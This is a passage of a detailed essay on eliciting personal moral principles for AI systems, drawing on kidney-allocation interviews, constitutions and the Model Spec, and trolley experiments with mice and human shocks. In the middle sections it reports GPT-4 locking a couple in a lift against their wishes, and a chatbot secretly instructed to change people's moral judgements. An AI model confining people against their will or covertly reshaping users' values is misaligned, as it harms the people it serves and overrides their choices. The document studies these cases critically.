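These gains are probably larger than a real survey would achieve. The simulated people sometimes made mistakes when choosing between patients, but they always reported their indecision honestly and without error. Real people may use "undecided" to avoid the effort of thinking, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. Someone who did this on every hard pair could make the algorithm estimate her priorities as more evenly weighted than they are. The algorithm also selected which pairs to present, and undecided answers may help less in a survey that uses random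 pairs.

The option's wording also matters, because "Flip a coin" is an instruction to the hospital, while "I can't decide" describes the participant. Some participants may have chosen the coin because they thought a lottery was the fairest way to allocate a kidney, and others because they didn't want to be responsible for the choice. A system should hold a lottery for the first group, but the second might want a doctor to decide.

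McElfresh and colleagues tried to infer why people were undecided from the pattern of their answers. In a second study, 132 people each compared 40 pairs of patients and could flip a coin instead of choosing, though 26 never did. For each of the other 106, the researchers fitted five explanations of indecision to half the answers and tested them on the rest. People might be undecided because the patients are too similar, because they are very different, because neither seems deserving enough, because both do, or because neither is better on every feature.

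No single explanation fitted everyone. Similarity between the patients explained indecision best for 29 people, and having two deserving patients did so for 22. Neither patient being better on every feature was not the best explanation for anyone. A neural network, which doesn't explain the indecision, fitted another 30 people best. Twenty answers are too few to be confident about any individual, so some people were probably matched to the wrong explanation. But if similarity were the only cause of indecision, as it is in many preference models, it should have fitted best for far more people.

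### Rules that people described in the interviews

A list of choices can also hide the rules that people follow. In the kidney interviews, Keswani and colleagues found that seven of the 20 participants ignored a feature they cared about when the two patients differed only slightly on it. In one pair, the patients differed by two years in time on the waiting list and by five years in expected life gained. A participant who thought both features mattered dismissed the difference in waiting time as too small and based the decision on life gained.

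A weighted sum can't do this, because it counts every difference, however small. Suppose someone values a year on the waiting list as much as a year of life gained, but ignores waiting times that differ by less than three years. Three patients need a kidney:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Years waited |
|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 1 |
| Y | 11 | 3 |
| Z | 10 | 5 |

This person chooses X over Y and Y over Z because the waiting times in each pair are close, so only years of life count. But the waiting times of X and Z differ by four years, so waiting time counts too, and Z wins by 15 to 13. No set of scores can reproduce these three choices, because X would have to score higher than Y, Y higher than Z, and Z higher than X. The person follows the same rule every time, but a Bradley-Terry model would have to treat at least one of the answers as a mistake.

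Other participants applied thresholds to the feature. The interviewers had told everyone that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Four participants took this to mean that waiting time becomes important only once a patient has waited about that long. For them, the difference between one year and three matters much less than the difference between five years and seven. Some models use only the difference between the two patients' values, so they would treat both gaps as equal.

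The importance of one feature could also depend on another. Two participants thought having children should count only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another gave waiting time more weight in one pair than in the previous one because the patients were otherwise more similar.

When the features favored different patients, eight participants ended up deciding by a single feature. Four gave the patients points, but not always as a weighted sum. One of them counted three advantages for patient A and two for patient B, giving each advantage one point regardless of its size. He also thought that children and years of life should count for more, and he chose A. When the points were tied in another pair, he decided by the feature he considered most important.

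Some participants revised their rules during the conversation. Two changed their minds about whether dependants should matter when the interviewer asked for their reasons. They might never have reconsidered in a forced-choice survey.

It is uncertain how much these rules would affect a system's decisions. Each participant compared only three pairs, too few to test whether they followed the rules they described. Cousins and colleagues built a richer model to capture such rules, but it barely improved average accuracy. As in the simulations, though, a good average can hide serious errors in particular cases. Keswani and colleagues also point out that participants may have been influenced by things they never mentioned, and might reason differently if a real patient's life depended on the answer.

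## Free-text principles and written reasons

Most of the rules people described in the kidney interviews would each fit in a sentence. Someone who writes "ignore waiting times that differ by less than three years" saves the designer from guessing that rule from choices that look inconsistent. Toggles, vignettes and comparisons limit people to distinctions the designer thought of, while free text lets them add their own.

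Free text can record a reason, which helps a system extend an answer to new cases. If someone writes that waiting time matters because dialysis is miserable, the system can favour a patient who has suffered badly for two years over one who has coped well for four, whereas a weight on years waited would favour the second patient. Text can also record an exception, such as "parents first, unless the other patient would gain at least 20 more years", or a rule about the other rules, such as "never consider race, whatever else I have written" or "if my principles disagree, ask a doctor". A sentence can also state a priority for the allocation rule as a whole, such as equal shares for two districts, which choices between single patients may never reveal.

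Other people can also inspect written principles easily. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) counts this as an advantage of training AI systems on published principles instead of crowdworkers' choices, because the public can understand and debate the principles. But a principle has no effect until someone or something interprets it, and two careful readers may interpret it differently.

### Two readings of one principle

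Suppose someone writes "give priority to those with most to gain", and two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has two young children and would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, while patient B has no children and would gain 15. If "gain" means only the patient's own years of life, B should get the kidney. If it also includes benefits to other people, A should get it, because each child would have 10 more years with a parent. Both readings are reasonable, and the sentence doesn't show which one the writer meant.

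Changing the principle to "most years of life to gain" settles this case, but not whether a year in poor health counts as a full year, or whether a near-certain 10 years beats a small chance of 40. Any software that applies the same numerical weights will get the same answer, even if the weights are wrong. But a language model must interpret a written principle each time it is applied, and the person who wrote it may never find out which interpretation the model used.

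In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 that it was a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm through inaction. Earlier passengers had mentioned a deadly virus and a strict lockdown. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 responded by locking them in for their own safety. Once told that some time had passed, it let them out, on the grounds that keeping them there might now do more harm than good.

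The researchers then measured how often readers disagree, using 56 principles from a constitution published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A constitution here is a list of written principles for training a model. In Constitutional AI, the training method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a randomly chosen principle. A model later judges which of two answers follows a principle better, and those judgements become training data. The new model therefore learns the judging model's interpretation of the principle.

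He and colleagues asked five language models whether the answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each of the 56 principles. For 20 of them, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a principle about equal treatment and another about desiring only humanity's benefit, at least one dissented in more than 85%. This measure requires only one dissenter in five, and stronger models might agree more often. Still, these models disagreed while applying the same sentence to the same conversation.

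The models usually read a principle broadly, based on its purpose, rather than narrowly, based on its literal wording. However, most read a ban on toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly, so a designer can't just correct for one constant tendency. Telling all five models how to interpret a principle generally made them agree more. He et al. also developed a way to rewrite a principle repeatedly until readers with different approaches reach the same verdicts.

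Both remedies make readers agree with each other, but that doesn't guarantee they agree with the writer. Five models could all give the same reading, the patient's own years of life, when the writer meant the children. The writer can correct that misreading only after seeing what the system would do with patients A and B.

### Conflicts and gaps in long documents

Even clear principles can conflict. The best evidence comes from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a combination of background values and explicit rules, which the company revises as it learns from use.

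Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used language models to write more than 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other. In one, a user about to face the company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The researchers collected answers from 12 models and scored them from 0 to 6 on how strongly they favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and answers diverged across most of the models on more than 70,000.

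Those figures don't show how often ordinary requests expose a conflict, because the researchers designed every request to contain one. Models from different companies also follow different documents, so a comparison of five OpenAI models, all trained to follow the Model Spec, is more informative. All five answers broke the Spec or left compliance unclear on 0.7% of the requests where the models agreed most and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. If five quite different answers all fail, there may be no answer that satisfies the Spec.

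Three more language models judged compliance, each with the whole Spec to read, and they often disagreed too. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. One judge approved because the curriculum contained nothing false. Another objected that leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate.

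Some of the disagreements came from missing detail in the Spec rather than from conflict. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model declined to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways to stay protected, while others offered nothing else. The judges passed all of these responses because the Spec was too coarse to distinguish a helpful refusal from an unhelpful one.

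*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) points out that disagreement between models is only indirect evidence of a faulty document. Models may also disagree because they differ in training or ability. And if they all resolve a contradiction in the same way, comparing their answers won't reveal it.

Xie and colleagues therefore examined the text itself. They split the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules and had a language model search for conflicts between rules of equal authority. To report a conflict, the model had to describe a situation in which both rules applied, explain why no answer could satisfy both, and show that nothing in the surrounding text resolved the conflict. It reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five. In one of them, a developer wants only a translation of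 "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" to feed into another program. One rule requires translating the sentence without comment, and another requires pointing out the false premise.

Five is a small number for 405 rules, but the definition excluded vague rules and conflicts that the Spec settles by giving one rule more authority than another. When the researchers stopped requiring a full explanation, the model flagged 221 conflicts, of which only three were real. An exception, a worked example or the order of authority resolved most of the others.

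Adding text can therefore reduce conflict if it explains how existing principles fit together, but adding more principles tends to increase it, because each new one can clash with all the others. Ten principles form 45 pairs, which a person could check in an afternoon, but 405 form more than 80,000. For one person's ethics, a few principles with plenty of exceptions and examples may work better than a long list, as long as those principles are specific enough. *C3AI* (2025) describes earlier research in which general principles about the good of humanity made a model fairly harmless, but specific principles were better at steering the details of its behaviour.

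### Principles that people write and vote on

The most direct way to get principles is to ask people for them. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 1,002 American adults wrote rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and anything offensive or irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

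Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they voted. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group that did. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. A statement supported by 90% of the large group and 85% of the small one scores 0.77. A second statement, supported by 99% of the large group and 70% of the small one, scores 0.69, although slightly more people agree with it overall. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the first statement would enter the constitution.

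This scoring protects the smaller group from being outvoted, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring also removes whatever the groups disagree about. That makes sense for a public chatbot, but a record of one person's ethics has to include the views that set that person apart.

Huang and colleagues also had to edit what people wrote. They merged similar statements and turned "AI should be respectful" into "Choose the response that is most respectful". Because their model had no way to report illegal activity, they left out a statement that AI should do so. That was a practical decision about a chatbot, but it means the constitution has no guidance on reporting for a later system that can contact the police.

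The public's constitution shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's but put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models were equally good at language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The researchers had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its principles. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, because people had voted on each statement separately.

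A later OpenAI project, *Collective alignment* (2025), asked people about examples instead of principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each request, and explained their rankings. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Researchers and language models then turned the disagreements into proposals for changing the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some of them.

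OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec is "inherently underspecified", so the 80% depends partly on which model interpreted it. Participants' written explanations helped to uncover what they meant. A researcher who read them inferred that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But nobody asked participants whether the final proposals matched their views, and someone can agree with a decision about one conversation but still reject the rule a company draws from it.

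### Principles inferred from choices

Another approach is to collect choices and have a language model infer the principles behind them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) does this with choices between pairs of texts. It looks for the short list of principles that best enables a language model to reproduce those choices.

The method has five steps. A language model suggests several principles that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar suggestions, then keeps one from each group at random. The language model applies each remaining principle to each pair, choosing one of the texts or marking the principle as irrelevant. Finally, the software discards principles that don't help predict the choices or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs, and ranks the rest by how many more choices they get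 right than wrong.

Findeis and colleagues tested whether the principles conveyed more than the model's own taste by reversing people's choices, so that the rejected text counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without any principles and 66% with principles inferred from 65 other reversed choices.

The researchers also produced a personal constitution of three principles for each of two users of a chatbot comparison site, based on nine choices from one user and 12 from the other. Each constitution helped a model predict the choices of the user it was based on, but not the other user's. However, the researchers had too few choices to set any aside for testing, and three principles could easily fit nine choices by chance.

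The filter that discards rarely relevant principles removes explanations that fit only a few odd answers. Those answers are often noise, but some may reflect a firm moral conviction about a rare case, such as a patient who needs a second kidney after neglecting the first. If that case appears in two comparisons out of 40, the filter removes the conviction too.

An inferred principle can also turn a habit into a rule. In one dataset, a principle of preferring numbered lists predicted 73% of the choices to which it applied, though few people would call that preference one of their principles. Findeis and colleagues warn that a principle may match people's choices without having influenced them, and that several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well.

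### Adding the reasons behind a choice

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) shows how badly a guess based only on choices can go wrong. A user typed "I have a flurk in my glooben!" to a chatbot. In one reply, the chatbot apologised for not speaking that language and asked the user to rephrase in English. In a longer reply, it said it didn't know the words "flurk" and "glooben" and asked for more context. The person comparing the replies preferred the longer one.

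This person wrote that the short reply seemed a little snarky and that its request for English was dismissive. Without that reason, their choice looks like a preference for detail. A system that learned "give more detail" from it would have learned nothing about being dismissive, and might have produced long, condescending answers. Someone who picks patient A over patient B may likewise be thinking of the children, the patient's probable age, or time on the waiting list.

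Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, uses written reasons to narrow down the possible explanations. It also uses general statements from a separate survey about how AI should behave. The method has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites each reason or statement as one or more general principles.
2. Software groups principles with similar meanings.
3. A language model summarises the most typical principles in each group as one new principle.
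4. Software scores the new principles and selects the best ones from each source.

The two sources need different scores. For principles based on reasons, the score is the number of choices a principle predicts correctly, divided by nine more than the number of choices to which it is relevant. Adding nine penalises principles that are rarely relevant. A principle that is right in all nine of its relevant cases scores 0.50, while one that is right in 90 of 120 scores 0.70. The general statements have no choices to predict, so the software gives higher scores to groups whose members closely resemble each other, using similarity as a rough sign of consensus.

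General statements capture concerns that people leave out when they give reasons about particular cases. People comparing chatbot answers mentioned fairness in 0.7% of their reasons, while 11.5% of the general survey statements mentioned it. Safety appeared in 2.5% of the reasons and 10.7% of the statements. Everyday answers rarely raise these issues, so people seldom have occasion to mention them. Similarly, a kidney survey that never mentions race would produce no principle against considering it, however strongly people felt.

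The researchers used two surveys to compare a ten-principle constitution from their method, the grounded constitution, with one inferred from choices alone. In one survey, 51 people read both constitutions in full. For their own use, 41 preferred the grounded constitution and 10 preferred the other, and the results were almost the same when they chose for the whole United States. In the other survey, 50 people rated principles individually, and the grounded constitution had no advantage. Ratings did not differ significantly on six of seven qualities, and the principles inferred from choices scored slightly higher on fairness.

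Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution by how its parts work together. This fits the results, but the experiment doesn't show that written reasons made the difference. Half of the grounded constitution came from the general statements, which the other constitution lacked. All 70 comments that praised safety, ethics or fairness, the themes the general statements supplied, came from people who preferred the grounded constitution. A fairer test of written reasons would compare two constitutions that both include the general statements.

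The researchers then trained a small language model on each constitution. The two models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (62.4% and 62.1%) and social bias (42.3% and 42.7%). But across 100 provocative requests, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the answers from the model with the grounded constitution and 37% of those from the other. Standard benchmarks can therefore miss a large change in moral behaviour. *MedConstBench* (2026), which tested ten models on medical ethics under four constitutions, also found uneven effects. Scores for doing good to the patient were already high and barely changed, while scores for autonomy and justice changed most.

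Participants in these surveys judged finished constitutions, but the people whose reasons and statements went into the grounded constitution never saw it. Bell and colleagues say their scores don't measure anyone's support and that the people affected should discuss and approve a constitution before a developer uses it. That step is easy for a personal record because only one person has to read the draft.

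### Choices against written instructions

If the same person can supply both choices and text, a designer has to decide which to rely on. The lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang compared the two. Its 267 participants could review their 13 choices while they wrote the instruction for their AI agent, and the researchers then tested the agents on 13 new choices. Bonuses depended partly on what the agents chose, so participants had a reason to write carefully.

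| What the agent knew about the person | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own instruction | 71% |
| An instruction that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The agent could already predict most choices without knowing anything about the person, so giving it the instruction raised its accuracy by only six percentage points, and giving it the person's choices raised it by only nine. Two questions were as useful as the instruction, but they had to be difficult or designed to reveal departures from standard economic theory, because almost everyone answered the easy questions alike.

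The weakness seems to lie in what people wrote, because text can convey nearly as much as choices. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an instruction from the same 13 choices, the agent did about as well as it did with the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. People were more likely to use words such as "highest" and "chance", while Claude was more likely to mention expected value. But instructions written by another model, GPT-5.4, gave an accuracy of 71%, no better than people's own.

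People with less orthodox preferences had the most trouble writing instructions. For example, someone may prefer a guaranteed small prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. Standard theory rules this out because both chances have fallen by three quarters. With each such departure from the theory, accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with the instruction and 2.6 for the agent with the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that more complicated preferences may be harder to put into words.

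Excluding ties, only 56% of participants picked the better agent, which is not significantly better than chance. Mistaken beliefs seem to explain this, since most participants chose the agent they expected to do better.

All of these choices were about money and risk, which limits what we can learn from the experiment about ethics. Every lottery came with exact amounts and probabilities, and presumably everyone wanted more money. Moral cases have no such common unit, so two choices are unlikely to reveal as much about how someone would allocate kidneys.

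How well a moral record predicts later choices is also a doubtful measure of its success. Someone might write "ignore social status" but tend to favour executives when comparing crash victims. The instruction would predict those choices poorly, yet it may be exactly what the person wants a car to follow.

People's difficulty in writing complete instructions probably carries over to moral preferences, since ethics is hardly easier to explain than a taste for risk. People may also be unable to tell which format represents their moral preferences better. These problems make it attractive to have a language model draft principles from a person's choices and let the person correct the draft. The draft will reflect any slips and biases in those choices, so the person should see what it implies for particular patients before approving it.

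A designer who stores both text and choices also needs to say which takes priority. When the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the written instruction 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49%. Without a stated priority, replacing one model with another could change which patient gets the kidney.

### Eliciting principles through conversation

A conversation can fix some problems with written principles as they arise. If someone says "those with most to gain", an interviewer can ask whether the patient's children count. Such questions were useful in the kidney interviews, where people explained thresholds and exceptions that would not have been clear from their choices alone. A chatbot could ask many people such questions cheaply. But a conversation can also change the views it is meant to record.

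In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people, mostly young adults, rated immoral acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly, on a nine-point scale. Each participant then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint of five and for a stricter view if it was below.

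Both kinds of persuasion worked. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of acts for which the chatbot had urged leniency fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and was 6.8 at the follow-up. Among the 26 people who had also heard arguments for strictness, the average rating of the acts those arguments addressed rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Ratings did not change significantly after conversations with the neutral chatbot. Views about how severely to punish the acts changed less consistently.

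Part of the change could be a statistical effect. An unusually high or low rating tends to be followed by a more moderate one, even without persuasion, because the first rating was partly due to chance. The chatbot always pushed ratings in that same direction. Ratings in the neutral condition started near the middle on average, so upward and downward drift might have cancelled out there. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. Randomizing the direction of persuasion for each case would have been a more convincing test.

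Participants rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. That evidence is indirect, because someone can notice persuasion and still like the persuader. The experiment also can't show how an honest interviewer would affect people, since one chatbot tried to change their minds and the other avoided morality altogether.

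Even so, an interviewer can influence someone without a hidden aim. Asking "So you think parents deserve priority?" supplies a principle that the person may accept because it sounds reasonable. Asking "why?" can also change minds, as it did for some of the kidney interviewees, but then the new reason comes from the person. A good record may need that kind of reflection.

Repeating the questions later won't reliably distinguish reflection from persuasion. Random slips tend to disappear when someone answers again, but the changes in this experiment were still there after two weeks, so an implanted view could pass for a stable conviction. It is safer to record people's answers both before and after the conversation. If the two differ, the designer can show the person both answers and the part of the conversation in between, and ask which answer the system should follow.

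## Whether moral answers predict moral conduct

People can answer a moral question sincerely and still act differently when the case is real. General values such as care and fairness predict everyday behaviour poorly. Answers to a dilemma ought to predict it better, because they concern one specific act. Researchers can't stage a real choice about who dies, so they have tested this with electric shocks and small sums of money.

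### One mouse or five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave students ten imagined dilemmas and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how appropriate it would be to harm one person to save several. One or two weeks later, 192 of these students each came alone to a laboratory and saw a cage of five mice and a cage of one, both connected to an electroshock machine. The experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students didn't know that when they chose. Another 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas, then read a description of the mouse choice and said what they would do.

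Of the students who only read about the mice, 34% said they would not press the button. Of those who stood in front of the cages, 16% did not press it.

The ratings predicted what students said they would do about imaginary mice. Each extra point in favour of harming one to save several multiplied the odds of saying they would press the button by 2.14, enough to raise a 66% chance to about 81%. With real mice in the room, each point multiplied the odds of pressing it by 1.35, which would raise an 84% chance to about 88%. Chance could easily explain an effect that small. Students who had favoured harming one to save several still pressed the button sooner, doubted themselves less and felt less uncomfortable.

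A designer who knew about the drop from 34% to 16% could correct for it, because it is a shift across the whole group. The weak link between ratings and acts is a bigger problem for a record of one person's preferences, because the ratings barely predict which students would press.

Some students doubted that the shocks were real. Researchers asked the students afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would come. The average answer was 55%, although by then the students had seen the timer run out without a shock. Only 12 said they had been certain, and excluding them did not change the results.

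### How much the mouse study can rule out

Four commentaries challenged the study in 2019. In one, Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant link in one group but not the other doesn't show that the links differ. They tested the difference directly and found that it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accepted the point but replied that with 275 students, this test had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference. They stood by the result for the real cages because, by their calculation, that part of the study had at least a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one in the hypothetical group.

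That figure looks too high. Given the published result, the true multiplier for the real cages could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14. Based on the same numbers, the chance of detecting a multiplier of 2.14 was only a little over half. The calculation seems to have treated 2.14 as the effect of one standard deviation in the ratings, but it was probably the effect of one point, and a standard deviation was only 0.7 points.

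In another commentary, Plunkett and Greene used the students' second rating, of how appropriate it would be not to cause the harm. They subtracted this from the first rating, and the difference came close to predicting the real act. Bostyn and Roets objected that subtraction treats a student who finds both options acceptable like one who finds neither acceptable. Preference models that use only the difference between two patients' scores lose information in the same way.

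### Shocks for human volunteers

Bostyn's group later replaced the mice with people. Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, had 794 participants choose whether to let two people receive a painful electric shock or have a third person shocked instead. All three were working with the researchers, and this time the shocks were real. Bostyn writes in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, an essay for general readers, that participants who chose to shock the third person had to approach that person, make eye contact and push a button attached to the person's shoulder.

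Answers to hypothetical dilemmas, collected two weeks earlier, did predict these choices. The paper describes the link as moderate, while Bostyn calls it "only very modest" in the essay.

Several differences could explain why a link appeared here and not with the mice. Four times as many people took part, which would cut the margin of error roughly in half. The victims were human, as in most trolley problems. The choice was also probably closer, with two people against one instead of five mice against one. With the mice, 84% of participants did the same thing, which left little variation for their answers to predict. Because the experiments differ in all these ways at once, they can't show which difference mattered. But given the later result, hypothetical answers probably provide some information about how people act.

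After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again. About a third switched, close to the 35% in *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper with 438 participants. Bostyn writes that knowing someone's first choice didn't help the researchers predict the second. This is compatible with two thirds of people repeating their choice. If 79% chose to shock the single person in each round, and the two choices were unrelated, about a third would still switch (2 × 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.33).

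Most of those who switched did so deliberately, mainly to spread the pain fairly by sparing whoever had already suffered. They cared about the whole series of choices, like Clara, who wanted two districts to get equal shares of kidneys. A system that learned from only the first choice might shock the same person every time.

Participants also gave reasons unrelated to the number of victims or a rule against harm. One thought the pair were better off because they had each other. Another didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim and left it to fate.

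Some details that seem important in dilemmas made no significant difference to the real choices, including how near the participant stood to the people who might be shocked. By contrast, *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports research in which people who felt physically closer to a potential victim were less willing to sacrifice them. A designer who gave distance its own weight because of such answers might add a consideration that hardly affects conduct. Distance may still affect real choices, but too weakly for the shock experiment to detect.

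### Virtual trolleys and small stakes

*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (2025), a review, describes research on pushing someone off a bridge to stop the trolley. Most people rejected the push on principle when asked to judge it, but acted to save the larger number in a virtual reality simulation. The shift is in the same direction as in the mouse experiment. However, a simulation makes the scene more vivid without making the harm real, so people may push a virtual person more readily than a real one.

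Real stakes can also make people more selfish than their answers suggest. In *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012), participants could give up money to prevent electric shocks to another person, whom they had met. They gave up less when the shocks were real than others said they would in an imagined version.

The kind of harm may also matter. In another commentary on the mouse study, Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) described their own experiment, in which children in a Ugandan orphanage would lose meals already allocated to them. They found the opposite of the mouse study's result. Bostyn and Roets replied that taking away a donated meal, weeks later and on another continent, is quite different from causing pain in the same room. The experiment also left the children with more meals than they would have had without it, whatever participants chose.

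Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, tested whether answers predict choices years later. He put other participants' $1 bonuses on the trolley tracks in place of people. Each of 301 participants made 15 choices about whether to divert the trolley, knowing that a choice might decide who got paid. All had answered six ordinary trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. Those who had consistently minimised deaths in those dilemmas were 13 percentage points more likely to minimise lost bonuses in every case, after adjusting for age, sex and several other differences.

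A link that lasts for years is impressive, but this one may partly reflect how carefully people read. Some of the choices were easy, such as diverting the trolley from a track with one bonus to an empty one. When Dickinson counted only the choices with bonuses on both tracks, the difference fell to seven points and narrowly missed statistical significance. He adjusted for scores on a test of careful thinking, but this may not fully remove the effect of attention. Costing a stranger a dollar is also much less serious than causing pain.

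### More questions or more detailed ones

Gawronski and Ng, in *Beyond Trolleyology*, consider the evidence on whether trolley answers predict real behaviour mixed. They point out that many studies measured the answer, the act or both only once, so random error could hide a link. A standard formula shows by how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of answers × reliability of acts)

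Reliability is the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. The ten ratings in the mouse study had a combined reliability of 0.86, which implies about 0.38 for a single rating. Suppose one real act has a reliability of 0.3 and the true correlation is 0.5.

| What researchers measure | Correlation they would expect to see |
|---|---|
| One answer and one act | 0.17 |
| Ten answers and one act | 0.25 |
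| Ten answers and ten acts | 0.42 |

The mouse study belongs in the middle row. Its ratings were fairly reliable, so asking the students about another ten dilemmas would have helped much less than watching them make several real choices.

Researchers can measure some kinds of conduct repeatedly. In a study that Gawronski and Ng describe, online workers predicted simulated coin flips and were paid for each prediction they reported as correct, so they could earn more by lying. One reported success is almost no evidence about a worker's honesty, but an honest worker would get at least 18 out of 20 right in only about one of every 5,000 sets of 20 flips.

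This supports asking more questions about the same preference rather than covering more preferences. Ten dilemmas that all set one life against several measure the same tendency ten times. If a designer instead divides ten questions among separate weights for children, drinking, age, waiting time and years gained, each weight gets only two answers. A designer who can't ask for more of the person's time may get better predictions by recording fewer distinctions.

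Asking more questions reduces only random error. If people refuse to cause harm more often on paper than in person, a thousand written dilemmas will just give a more precise estimate of how often they refuse on paper.

### Consequences, norms and inaction

A student who didn't press the button may have objected to harming the single mouse, preferred not to intervene, or been unable to decide within 20 seconds. The CNI model, which Gawronski and Ng review, is meant to separate three influences on answers to moral dilemmas: sensitivity to consequences (*C*), sensitivity to moral norms (*N*) and a general preference for inaction (*I*).

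Researchers estimate them using four versions of each dilemma. Suppose a hospital has promised a kidney to one patient. In two versions, a doctor can break the promise to help someone else, so a norm forbids acting. In the other two, a colleague is about to break the promise and the doctor can stop the colleague, so the norm demands acting. Within each pair, acting does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other.

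The model assumes that a person goes by the consequences with probability *C*. If they don't, they follow the norm with probability *N*. If they do neither, they choose inaction with probability *I*. Someone with *C* = 0.3, *N* = 0.5 and *I* = 0.6 would act this often:

| | Acting does more good than harm | Acting does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| The norm forbids acting | 44% | 14% |
| The norm demands acting | 79% | 49% |

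The two figures in each row differ by 30 percentage points, which gives *C*. The difference between the rows then gives *N*, and what remains gives *I*. A standard trolley problem measures only the 44%. A person who cared about neither consequences nor norms, and chose inaction 56% of the time, would produce the same figure.

Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object that the model doesn't allow for mistakes, because it assumes that anyone who goes by consequences or norms always gives the matching answer. Suppose someone cares only about consequences but clicks the wrong button 10% of the time. They act in 90% of the cases where acting does more good and in 10% of the cases where it does more harm. The model then estimates *C* at 0.8 instead of 1, so their carelessness is counted as a weaker concern for consequences.

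Quinlan and Cohen also suggest a simpler explanation for the mouse result. Standing in front of the cages may have made students readier to press the button without changing how they reasoned about the mice. If so, the 18-point difference between the groups doesn't show that real situations make people care more about saving the larger number. The experiment can't settle this, because pressing the button always spared more mice. A version in which pressing it harmed more mice would help separate concern for numbers from a general readiness to act.

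### Whether a system should follow words or acts

When someone's words and acts conflict, the act may show weakness or bias, and the words may show how the person wants to appear.

Participants who kept money while someone else received shocks had an obvious financial temptation, which a system acting for them has no reason to copy. But in the mouse experiment, nobody profited from pressing the button, so greed can't explain why people acted differently from what others said they would do.

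The best argument for relying on what people do, rather than what they say they would do, is that people are bad at imagining situations they have never faced. Colman and colleagues suggest that the mouse result could reflect a "hot–cold empathy gap", in which people who are calm misjudge what they will want when they are emotional. People who are present can also notice things that a written case leaves out. In the human experiment, participants responded to who had already been shocked, which most surveys would not mention.

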